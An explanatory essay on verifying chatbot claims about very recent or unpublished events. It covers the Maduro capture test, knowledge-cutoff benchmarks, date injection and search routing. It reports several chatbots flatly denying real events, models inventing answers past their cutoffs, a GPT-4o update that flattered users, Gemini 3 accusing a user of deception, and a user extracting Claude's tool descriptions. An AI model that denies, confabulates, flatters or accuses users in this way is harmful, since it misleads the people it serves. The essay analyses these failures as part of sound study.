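# Verifying AI claims about very recent events and unpublished material

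## What makes a claim too recent to check

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents that ends at some date. People also ask it about what came afterwards, such as this morning's news, a story that reporters are still piecing together, or a report that nobody has published. The answers are hard to check because a fact-checker normally compares a statement with a reliable source, such as an official record or an encyclopedia article, and in these cases there may not be one.

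### The Maduro test

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces bombed targets across northern Venezuela, raided President Nicolás Maduro's compound in Caracas, and took him and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, asked chatbots about the operation.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, whose makers advertise real-time content from the web, also rejected the premise and gave Maduro as president "as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right. No company can train a model on news a few hours old, so those two correct answers must have come from a search.

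Wired called the wrong answers about a January 2026 raid "expected behavior" because the training data behind its version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes that explanation. The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in the decision whether to search. Live search is slow and expensive, so chatbot companies use automatic routing, software that decides for each question whether to run a search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The article takes this to mean that the question received less computing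 effort, and so perhaps an answer from stale data.

The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no record of the raid, but not why it failed to search the web, which OpenAI advertises that it can do. On that point, the Tow Center has the stronger argument. Marcus offers a rival explanation for the quick recovery. He got correct answers from ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett's test and supposed that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem.

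If so, the patch worked poorly. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), published on the day of the Tow Center's retest, describes the Indian outlet's own test. Google's Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok all confirmed the capture. ChatGPT found news reports but presented them as speculation, and later in the same test it called the event fictitious and denied that Donald Trump was the sitting US president. Republic World blamed a cutoff of 31 August 2025, but that cannot explain the last error, because Trump had taken office that January. An older model, like the one Wired used, would be a better explanation.

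Chatbots had failed in the same way in July 2024. In the hour after President Biden left the presidential race, almost every popular chatbot either denied that he had dropped out or declined to answer, according to the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*.

### Memory, retrieval and the answer key

The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Some companies publish these dates. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The company released the model that June, so it was already months out of date at release. A model's *memory* is what it can state from training alone, and ChatGPT's denial came from memory.

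*Retrieval* means fetching documents, usually by web search, and giving them to the model before it answers. A company can also supply text without a search. For example, Claude Opus 5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. In June, Anthropic suspended access to two other models for nearly three weeks because of US export controls. Opus 5 can confirm this because Anthropic put a notice about it in the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the text of those instructions, states that the model knows of the suspension "only from this notice".

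A *reference corpus* is a body of text that a checker treats as reliable enough to check claims against. *Ground truth* is the settled answer that decides whether a claim is right or wrong. The two can easily differ, though people often treat them as the same thing. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots questions drawn from same-day BBC reports and used the articles as the answer key. One of the Hindi articles gave the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%. English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%, and models that relied on those reports were marked wrong. The key recorded what one article reported, which may or may not be the true figure.

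An out-of-date corpus does more damage. A checker who compared the chatbots' 3 January answers with an encyclopedia printed the month before would have marked ChatGPT's denial correct and Claude's answer wrong.

### Settled, unsettled and unpublished

By the time Barrett asked, the capture was no longer in doubt. Trump had announced it, and as Marcus points out, accurate reporting was already there to find. The facts were settled and merely later than the cutoff. The remedy for that is search, and it works well. The BBC questions offered five options each, so blind guessing would score 20%. With search switched on, the models that Suzgun and colleagues compared scored 89–97%; with it switched off, 51–61%. (The second range is surprisingly high. A model with a good sense of how the world usually goes can often pick the likeliest option, which is a long way from having the news.)

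A few hours earlier, search would have been much less useful. An Atlantic article excerpted on the blog beSpacific describes the point when footage of explosions in Venezuela was circulating on X and some users were already asking Grok why Trump was bombing the country. They had correctly assumed that the United States was responsible, but the footage alone could not establish it. The explosions were then an *unsettled event*, one whose facts are still unknown, disputed or changing when somebody makes the claim. The remedy is to wait, or to look for corroboration from sources that do not all derive from one another, which is a large part of how journalists handle early reports.

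Unpublished material is different again, because somebody already has the answer. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its chatbot, Claude, but leaves out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. The programmer Simon Willison wanted to read them, so he asked Claude for an exact copy and got a list. Searching the web won't show whether the list is accurate, and neither will waiting, unless Anthropic publishes the descriptions. A checker needs access to the original, or to someone who has it.

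Searching and waiting each fail when applied to the wrong kind of claim. A search during an unsettled event can turn up many copies of the same early guess. Waiting for unpublished material may not help, because it may never be published. When the facts are already settled, a system that waits withholds an answer that anyone could find in a minute.

The division applies to individual claims, and one event usually involves claims of several kinds. On the day of the raid, the White House confirmed Maduro's capture while photographs supposedly showing guards escorting him across an airfield spread online. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that some of them came from Google's image tools. A chatbot with correct information about the capture could still have wrongly described the photographs as evidence of it.

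### Four hard cases

A death toll may still be rising when it is reported. Venezuelan officials, for example, reported at least 23 of their security officers killed in the raid. Later accounts put the Venezuelan military dead at either 23 or 47, and the usual overall figure of about 80 deaths, which includes 32 Cubans, adds up only with the higher number. The claim that officials have reported at least 23 deaths was settled as soon as they reported it, and a search could confirm it, but whether the raid killed 23 Venezuelan officers is still open on the published figures. The division between settled and open claims therefore holds as long as the answer keeps the words "at least", the source and the date, which chatbots and headlines tend to drop.

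An official statement that its issuer later withdraws is a harder case. Suppose a ministry announces on Monday that a general has resigned, then retracts the announcement on Tuesday as a mistake. On Monday the claim looked settled because any search would have found an official record of it, but the general had not resigned. After the retraction, the only fact still established is that the ministry made the announcement. Calling a fact settled is therefore a judgement, made on the evidence available at the time, and it can be wrong.

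The answer about the general was wrong from the start, but an error like this is easy to confuse with a true statement that has expired. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. An answer of "suspended" given on 20 June was correct and needs only a date beside it.

A checker has three claims to verify about a leaked document: what it contains, where it came from, and whether it is right. Anyone with a copy can check the first, even though the document was never formally published. Confirming that it is genuine takes someone who holds the original, and finding more copies on other websites doesn't help. Even a genuine document may be wrong about its subject, as when a real internal memo contains a bad sales forecast. Willison's list raises much the same problem, with the added difficulty that the only evidence of the original is a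 language model's output.

Scheduled events are the clearest of the four. On 31 July 2025 Myanmar's military junta ended the country's state of emergency and declared that an election would follow in December. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes this as a test item and counts it as new information for six models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence attached to the item gives the polling day as still "to be determined". A search that August could have confirmed that the junta had announced an election, but not who would win it. Unlike a death toll, which exists before anyone has counted it, an election result does not exist before the vote, so a system can offer at most a forecast, labelled as one. The same evidence also goes out of date. A chatbot that relied on it in 2026 would describe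 the election as still planned after its date had passed.

### False, unsupported and not yet checkable

A claim is *false* when it conflicts with the facts. It is *unsupported* when whoever makes it lacks evidence for it, though it may well be true. It *cannot yet be checked* when the checker doesn't yet have evidence that would settle it. The X users who blamed the United States while only the footage was circulating made a true but unsupported claim that most readers could not yet check.

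Perplexity told Wired that credible reporting did not support the premise, and then that there had been no invasion, as if the second statement followed from the first. The first was also wrong, because the reporting existed and the system had missed it. CJR allows that the answer was "technically accurate" because it described Maduro as president as of late 2025. That is too generous, because the date applies only to the statement about who was president, and the answer also said flatly that no invasion had taken place.

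At least one developer had written rules against this slide before the raid. Anthropic's *system prompts* told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search whenever a user asked about events after its cutoff, with particular care over "specific binary events" such as deaths, elections and major incidents. They also told it to avoid overconfident claims about search results "or lack thereof", so that it would not treat finding nothing as grounds for a denial. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to practise *abstention*, or declining to give a verdict. It was to neither agree with nor deny claims about anything after January 2025, and to point the user to web search. The November 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 5 keep a version of this abstention rule for later claims that the model cannot verify without searching. A model may not follow these instructions, and they leave most of the hard cases open. A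 rule to search doesn't settle how a model should handle a death toll that three outlets report differently, and a model that abstains on everything after its cutoff can't tell a user who won last night's match.

The difficulty is as great for an overseer, the person or program that approves or grades the answer. Before a reference answer exists, it is unclear what a system should assert and by what standard an overseer should judge it. Delaying grading until the facts are known does not solve this, because a chatbot that guessed from footage alone that US forces were bombing Venezuela would get full marks, while one that replied that nobody had yet confirmed who was responsible would get none.

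## Knowledge cutoffs and what models know about their own

To judge whether a chatbot could have remembered an event, an overseer needs a date at which its memory stops. Claude Haiku 4.5 has at least four such dates. Anthropic's support page says its training data ends in July 2025. The company also lists a "reliable" cutoff of February 2025, and its instructions for the chatbot put the cutoff at the end of January. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested the model's recall of past market movements and found that it stopped in October 2024.

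A model's *reported* cutoff is the date its developer publishes. Its *stated* cutoff is the date it gives when asked. Its *revealed* cutoff, which only testing can find, is the date after which it answers incorrectly or has no answer. These dates can differ by years.

### Why there is no clean line

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. An earthquake produces news reports in the first week, then an encyclopedia article, engineering studies, lawsuits, anniversary pieces, and a mention whenever another earthquake strikes. If a model's training data ends a month after the earthquake, it includes only the first reports. Training data therefore covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, even if the developer left nothing out.

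Claude Opus 4.6's training data ran to August 2025, seven months after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Willison reports that Anthropic still had to state in the model's standing instructions that Trump was president, because it would otherwise deny it. Older text about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election made that denial more likely. Anthropic removed the statement for Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026.

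In early work on this problem, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various open models predicted each version. The month whose text a model predicts best is its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the effective cutoff was also March 2020. But for RedPajama models, whose training data included a copy from March 2023, it was mid-2019.

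The cause was old text in new collections. Developers take much of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically copies large parts of the web, and a 2023 crawl contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Software that removes duplicates often misses these older versions, because two versions of an article may differ by only a few words. The Pile avoided the problem because its makers included their copy of Wikipedia three times. In a model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp match with March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. So a model can be years out of date on a subject even though the current article was in its training data.

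The type of text also matters. The same method was also used on New York Times articles, which accumulate but aren't continually revised, and there it placed the cutoffs where the developers' data ended.

Developers also train models in stages, and each stage can end at a different date. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as pretrained on a large mix of data and then put through "substantial post-training" to make it a useful assistant. The pretraining data includes text generated by other models, which may reflect those models' older knowledge.

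*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a much sharper cutoff. It tested models on forecasting questions about events before and after the cutoff and scored the answers by squared error, where lower is better. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at January 2025. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard (0.232 against 0.243), so the jump came from what the models knew. This is compatible with gradual thinning, because coverage gets poorer towards the end of the training data and then almost stops.

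### Finding the edge with 1,713 questions

The method in *Dated Data* needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, which companies with closed models rarely release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's answers to questions. The researchers started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by topic within each day. A language model then drafted about 8,400 questions from these items. The researchers checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers nobody could reliably have given before the news broke. A question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 met that standard, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo did not.

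Each model had to answer briefly or reply that it didn't know. Another model marked every answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its marks closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

That produces a long series of scores in date order. An algorithm called PELT then splits the series into pieces so that the scores within each piece stay close to their average. Each extra split carries a penalty, so PELT splits only where the average has clearly shifted, and the researchers don't have to set the number of splits in advance. They counted refusals separately, because developers may train a model to decline questions about events after some date even if its data covers them.

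The table gives Pęzik and colleagues' results for seven models. "Declined" is the share of questions each model declined after the last drop.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Stated cutoff | Drops in accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
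| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |

GPT-4o is the simplest case of the three. Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 until November 2024, although its self-reported cutoff was more than a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards.

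The earlier drop in Sonnet 4 is more likely due to something it has in common with other models than to the end of a first training stage, which is the explanation Pęzik and colleagues suggest. In their results, at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop in the second half of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage in the same fortnight. The shared cause could be harder questions after that date or a change in the web text that all the models learned from.

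GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is the most worrying. Its stated cutoff is September 2021, yet it answers questions about the next two years about as well as any others. After September 2023 its average falls to 0.19, but it still attempts about two-thirds of the questions, whereas a model that acted on its stated cutoff would have declined everything after 2021. Stating an early cutoff evidently does not stop a model from inventing answers about later events. Small models decline even less often; Gemma 3 4B, for example, declined only 13% of questions after its accuracy dropped.

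GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, had a reported cutoff of September 2021. A model has no record of when its developer collected its data. Unless someone supplies the date, it can only repeat what its training text contains, and much of that text is about older chatbots. That would explain the answer, though Pęzik and colleagues also consider deliberately cautious training a possible cause.

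The benchmark has some noise. A model can guess the winner of a tennis semi-final correctly half the time, and the marking model may give credit to an answer that George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although he died that March. These errors make the scores less precise, but they would rarely shift a drop caused by a model refusing 95% of the questions.

Newer models have the same lag between reported and revealed cutoffs. Jia gave models only a month and asked how the market had moved, repeating the question up to 20 times. The revealed cutoff was the last month a model still recalled. Of seven models with both a reported cutoff and a measurable one, five had a revealed cutoff earlier than the reported one. The gap was six months for GPT-5.5, three for Claude Sonnet 5, and seven to eight for two Gemini 2.5 models. Llama 3.1 70B's revealed cutoff matched its reported one exactly, and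 GPT-5.4-mini's was a month later than reported, which is within the method's error.

Reported dates also need careful reading. Anthropic defines its reliable cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and lists the end of the training data separately. That probably explains why an older version of its support page gives March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4 and the table above gives January. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 as both dates for a model released on 1 September. It would be surprising if the model's knowledge of June 2026 were as good as its knowledge of earlier years, since people had written so little about that month by the time the data ended.

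Some developers don't report their models' knowledge cutoffs. *Re-Search* (2026), a study that needed cutoffs for six models, found none reported for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and used Jia's estimate of December 2024.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

A model that misstates its cutoff might still judge well whether it knows a particular fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts were monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

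In the first task, the model picks the right value from a short list, for example whether US inflation in June 2023 was 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% or 2.8%. In the second, each value appears twice, once labeled as something the model knows and once as a guess, so a single choice gives both an answer and a claim about whether the model knows it. The researchers worded this task both as recall and as prediction. The third task keeps the prediction wording and adds a pretend date ("Assume that today is May 31, 2023").

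Repeating the previous month's figure would often give the right answer, so Qian and colleagues left out the numbers where this worked. On the remaining 1,340 facts, guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 scored 76%, but in the recall version of the test it claimed to know only 38% of the facts.

That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the 76% includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 either knew a fact or guessed blindly, the share *k* that it knew satisfies *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*) = 0.76, which makes *k* about 0.67. The 38% also covers all 2,226 facts, including recent ones that GPT-5 was right not to claim. A large gap still remains. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same correction widens the gap, because its score of 43% corresponds to knowing about 22% of the facts, and it claimed to know 48%.

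The claims carry some information. When GPT-5 claimed to know a fact, it was right 95% of the time. Its denials were much less reliable, because it still picked the right value for 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51. Share prices account for much of the gap between what GPT-5 got right and what it claimed to know. It got 59% of them right but claimed to know only 5%. Perhaps its training discouraged it from claiming to know exact figures. Llama's claims were less informative. It was right 58% of the time when it claimed knowledge and 29% when it didn't.

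For GPT-5, correct answers and claims of knowledge both ended with figures for the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's reported cutoff date. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims of knowledge continued for another seven quarters, until early 2023.

Mid-2021 is very early for a model with a reported cutoff of December 2023, which shows how much the revealed cutoff depends on the subject. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same model had a revealed cutoff of September 2023. The closely related Llama 3.1 70B could recall the direction of the market up to December 2023. A model is likely to retain the fact that a market fell even if it has lost, or never properly learned, the exact monthly figures.

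With the pretended date, GPT-5's claims to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. This suggests that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't stop it from using that knowledge. Qian and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions about US financial facts, and their models are no longer the newest, so the percentages may not apply to current systems or to ordinary news.

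### Where a model gets today's date

A model has no clock, so someone has to give it the date as text, usually in its standing instructions, or system prompt. Anthropic has said it puts the current date there for users of its website and apps. Those prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies' programs use the model, so developers may need to supply the date themselves. Search results also contain dates, though an old article can just as easily suggest an old date. A user can also mention the date.

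Many open models get the date from a chat template, which is code shipped with the model to format a user's message before the model receives it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six such models. Five read the computer's clock, but the template for Llama 3.1 inserts 26 July 2024 unless somebody sets another date, so a program that never sets one gives the model the same date every day.

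A model that isn't given a date has to infer one from what it has learned, and it tends to guess too early. Zahran and colleagues cite previous research in which models defaulted to knowledge older than their cutoff. This is what we would expect from thinning, since most of the training text describes earlier years. A model that guesses too early may treat a real event as one that hasn't happened yet.

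A wrong date can also do harm, because models usually treat it as correct. Jia gave models real economic data labeled with a date 66 months off. In all six models from the 2026 generation, pessimism tracked the false date. Forecasts were gloomier when that date fell in a crisis such as autumn 2008, even though the figures came from another period.

Zahran and colleagues also changed the date on questions that had nothing to do with dates. They ran their six models on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming. Rerunning a test with everything fixed gave exactly the same answers, so any difference had to come from the date. When they changed one ordinary date from 2024 to 2026 to another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Overall scores moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled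 out.

Moving the date in the input by one day changed 4.3% of the answers. Changing the number of questions processed together changed 4.2%, so most of the date's effect is probably general jitter rather than reasoning about time. Unlike other sources of jitter, the date changes by itself. None of the eleven widely used testing programs that the researchers inspected holds it constant by default, so the same test may give a model different input on Monday and Tuesday.

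Strange dates lowered scores more. The researchers searched for the dates that most reduced each model's performance, and one in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the general-knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. The model often refused to answer and cited its December 2023 knowledge cutoff, which the template prints directly above the date. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, editing the printed cutoff removed much of the loss from other odd dates, so that line affects the model's behavior, though not through any simple comparison of the two dates. No ordinary date caused a statistically significant loss. The tests did not include questions about recent events, where a wrong date would presumably matter more.

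### What an overseer can do with a stated cutoff

The printed line also makes a model's answer about its own cutoff weak evidence, because the model may just be repeating that line. Llama 3.1 8B gives its cutoff as December 2023, the date in its template and in Meta's documentation, but its accuracy on the news questions fell in March 2023. An overseer who checks the model's answer against the documentation therefore gets no independent confirmation. In a long conversation, an earlier answer may also have come from a different model. One of Anthropic's published prompts warns Claude that users can switch models partway through, so an earlier message with a different cutoff may be accurate for the model that wrote it.

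The consequences of a wrong cutoff depend on whether it is too early or too late. Grok-4's stated cutoff is too early, so an overseer who believes it will ask for sources that weren't strictly needed. Kimi K2's stated cutoff is three months after its accuracy collapses, so an overseer who believes it will trust the model's memory in the months where it is least accurate.

A model's release date is more useful as an outer limit on its training data. An open model can't have been trained on events after its release, so a specific answer about a later event must come from retrieval or guesswork. The limit is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer may update the model after release. For events shortly before the reported cutoff, the model's memory may be right, but the overseer should ask for a source. Given the lags that Jia measured, six months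 is a reasonable margin for a recent model on general news, but exact figures need a longer one.

An overseer who needs a better estimate of a model's knowledge cutoff on a subject can measure it by asking the model questions about events with known dates, with search switched off and the date fixed. Jia's full audit of GPT-5.4-mini cost $19.30. A chatbot in ordinary use isn't tested this way before each reply, and if it decides for itself when to search, it relies on the same poor estimate of where its knowledge ends.

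## Invented answers, outdated answers and denials

Suppose a city's mayor resigns in March, two months after a chatbot's knowledge cutoff, and her deputy takes over. In April, several people ask the chatbot about the change, and it answers from memory.

Suppose a mayor resigned in March. One user asks why, and the chatbot replies that she had lost a vote on the transport budget, although no such vote took place. This is *confabulation*, a fluent, specific answer with no basis in memory or in retrieved text. Another user asks who the mayor is and gets the old mayor's name, an *outdated answer* that was correct until March. A third asks how the new mayor is doing, and the chatbot replies that there is no new mayor because the old one never resigned. This is a *denial*, a claim that a real event did not happen, made because the model has no record of it. A fourth user, who has misheard the news,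 asks how long a prison sentence the old mayor received. The chatbot answers "two years" although no court has tried her, and so *accepts a false premise*.

One reply can contain several of these errors. The two-year sentence is both a confabulation and an accepted premise, and Perplexity's answer about Maduro was both outdated and a denial. Separating the errors still helps because they need different corrections. Adding a date repairs an outdated answer. Instead of denying an event, the chatbot should say that it has no record of it. It should correct a false premise before answering anything else. An invented detail must be removed even if it happens to be right, because the chatbot had no grounds for it.

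### How training produces each error

In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. To answer a question, it picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true. A token can be probable because the fact appeared many times in the training text, or only because it fits the sentence.

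The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, uses the example of MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings calculated from text by a fixed rule. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may well remember it. A model is much less likely to have seen the hash of "gremlin", but it can still produce 32 characters that look just as convincing and are almost certainly wrong. OpenAI wants its models to give the hash of "hello" and to recommend a proper tool for "gremlin". Questions about news after the cutoff resemble the "gremlin" question, except that news is easier to guess. Mayors resign for a small number of common reasons, so an invented reason will sometimes be correct.

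A model can give an outdated answer without inventing anything. If a city's mayor changes after the training cutoff, the old mayor's name follows "the mayor is" in many training documents and the new mayor's name follows it in none, so the old name is the most probable continuation. The same can happen with a change in the last months before the cutoff, which few training documents cover.

After this first stage, developers tune the model on sample conversations and reward the kinds of answers that people or grading programs prefer. Tuning can reduce invented answers by teaching the model to admit ignorance, but it can also encourage them if graders give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

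Denials probably result more from tuning. Developers want chatbots to correct hoaxes, so they have good reason to reward replies that correct startling falsehoods. But the model has no record of either the hoax or last week's real news, so it can respond to both with the same correction. The wording comes from fact-checking articles in the training data. No developer has published an analysis that traces a particular denial to its cause, but Perplexity's reply about Maduro fits this explanation. According to CJR, the reply suggested that any "sensational claims" the user had seen probably came from misinformation.

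Accepting a false premise is closer to ordinary conversation, since most written questions assume something true and most replies build on the assumption. Tuning makes a model more likely to accept one if users reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and later said that an extra reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids this kind of flattery. For objective questions, OpenAI wants the facts in the answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question.

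A model without search has no information about a recent resignation, so it can't distinguish a real one from an invented one. If its developer trains it to challenge more premises, it will accept fewer false ones but deny more real events. A model can avoid both mistakes only by searching or by withholding a verdict.

### The argument from silence

A denial rests, at least implicitly, on an inference that historians call the argument from silence:

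1. If a major event had happened, my training data would describe it.
2. My training data does not describe it.
3. Therefore the event did not happen.

Training can lead a chatbot to say "That didn't happen" without working through these steps, but the denial is justified only if something like this argument is sound.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise that the training data would describe any major event is seriously flawed. It is true of events well before the cutoff, doubtful for the last few months before it, and false afterwards. The other premise, that the data doesn't describe the event, looks weaker because a model can't search its training data and has only what it can recall. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 had learned many of the financial facts it denied knowing. But for an event as major as a head of state's capture, failure to recall it is a fairly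 good sign that the data doesn't describe it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the event happened, before anyone considers the model's memory. Let *r* be the chance that the model would have a record of the event if it had happened. Assume also that the model has no record of events that never took place. Silence can then arise in two ways. Either the event happened and left no record, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or it did not happen, which has probability 1 − *p*. The two add up to 1 − *pr*, so

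P(event | silence) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

Suppose a startling event has a prior probability of 1%. If it would have happened well before the cutoff, the chance of a record in the model's memory might be 99%. When there is no record, the formula gives 0.0001 / 0.9901, or about 0.01%, so a flat denial is reasonable. If the event would have happened after the cutoff, the chance of a record is zero and the formula gives 1%, the same as the prior. For an event in the last months before the cutoff, a 50% chance of a record gives about 0.5%, half the prior.

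When an event would have needed long preparation, a model's lack of information about it can count against its having happened, even after the cutoff. For example, if a model has no information about plans for a royal wedding, that is slight evidence against one taking place a month after its training data ends. This doesn't apply to a surprise raid, because there would be no public plans for the data to include.

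A probability of 1% is still low, and a chatbot has good reason to be doubtful. Many startling claims that users bring to chatbots are hoaxes, jokes, misunderstandings or deliberate tests. Even on the day of a real event, some of what users bring will be false, as the AI-generated photographs of Maduro's capture were. A chatbot that accepted every claim would spread the false ones. But a 1% probability does not justify the certainty of "That didn't happen", which presents a guess about how often such events occur as a finding about this one.

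The user's question is also evidence, which the calculation so far leaves out. People ask about a president's capture far more often when a president has just been captured. Suppose they are 50 times as likely to ask about a real capture as about an imaginary one. The prior odds of 1 to 99 then become 50 to 99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 34%. For an event well before the cutoff, the same question would raise the probability only from 0.01% to about 0.5%, so a denial would still be reasonable. Celebrity deaths are different because false reports of them circulate so widely. If people are only twice as likely to ask about a real death as about a rumored one, 1% becomes about 2%. No published test has measured these ratios, and a chatbot without search can't estimate them well. Still, these examples show that no single level of doubt suits every startling claim, and that a search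 helps far more than careful reasoning about priors.

Models' denials are most persistent when they concern the current date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, and described on X how it would not accept that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model repeatedly rejected his attempts to prove the year and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, until a Google search confirmed he was right. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model then said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

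If the model assumes the year must be 2024, it will treat every article dated 2025 as fake, and a user who produces more of them will only look more determined to deceive it. More evidence cannot correct this assumption, because the model treats all contrary evidence as trickery. The model could have avoided the mistake without searching. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people go on using them for a year or more. Before it sees any evidence, a model's best assumption is therefore that the current date is later than anything in its training data.

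### How a system decides to search

Either the model or separate routing software can trigger a search. Developers train many models to write search requests in a fixed format. The surrounding software recognizes the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. Routing software makes the choice before the model answers. Users can often switch search on or off themselves. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, search is available by default for all of ChatGPT's models. ChatGPT may still answer without searching, and OpenAI advises users to check whether a reply cites sources from the web.

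A model that decides for itself whether to search should do so when its memory is inadequate, but it has to judge this from memory. It has a clear reason to search when a detail is obviously missing, such as today's share price, but not when the information it remembers is false. If its most probable answer to "Why did the mayor resign?" is "She didn't", the question looks like one it can already answer.

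Routing software can make the same mistake. The Tow Center says it relies on signals from the question and its context, and may wrongly infer that the training data is enough. CJR adds that AI companies do not disclose how their routing works, and that it probably changes constantly and differs between companies. This makes the problem hard to study from outside, and users cannot tell which questions will get an outdated answer. The Tow Center therefore rejects Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past. It calls a failure to search on a plain question about current events "a product defect" in any system sold on its real-time search. That seems right, at least when the user has left search on. A warning about the training cutoff is useful, but users cannot see which signal caused the system to skip the search.

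The best published measurements of these decisions come from *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), a small test of five commercial models. The test used 400 multiple-choice questions that a language model had drafted from news articles. Half were about general knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half were about facts from articles dated 17 or 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers knew, those dates were after the models' cutoffs. Every question had four answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". Each model answered all 400 questions twice, once with its vendor's search tool available and once without.

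In the table, a needless search is one made for a general-knowledge question, and a missed search is a news question for which the model did not search. The last column gives the share of news questions each model answered correctly with search available.

| Model | Needless searches | Missed searches | News questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 8.5% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 10% | 83% |
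| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 36% | 26% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 80% | 42% |

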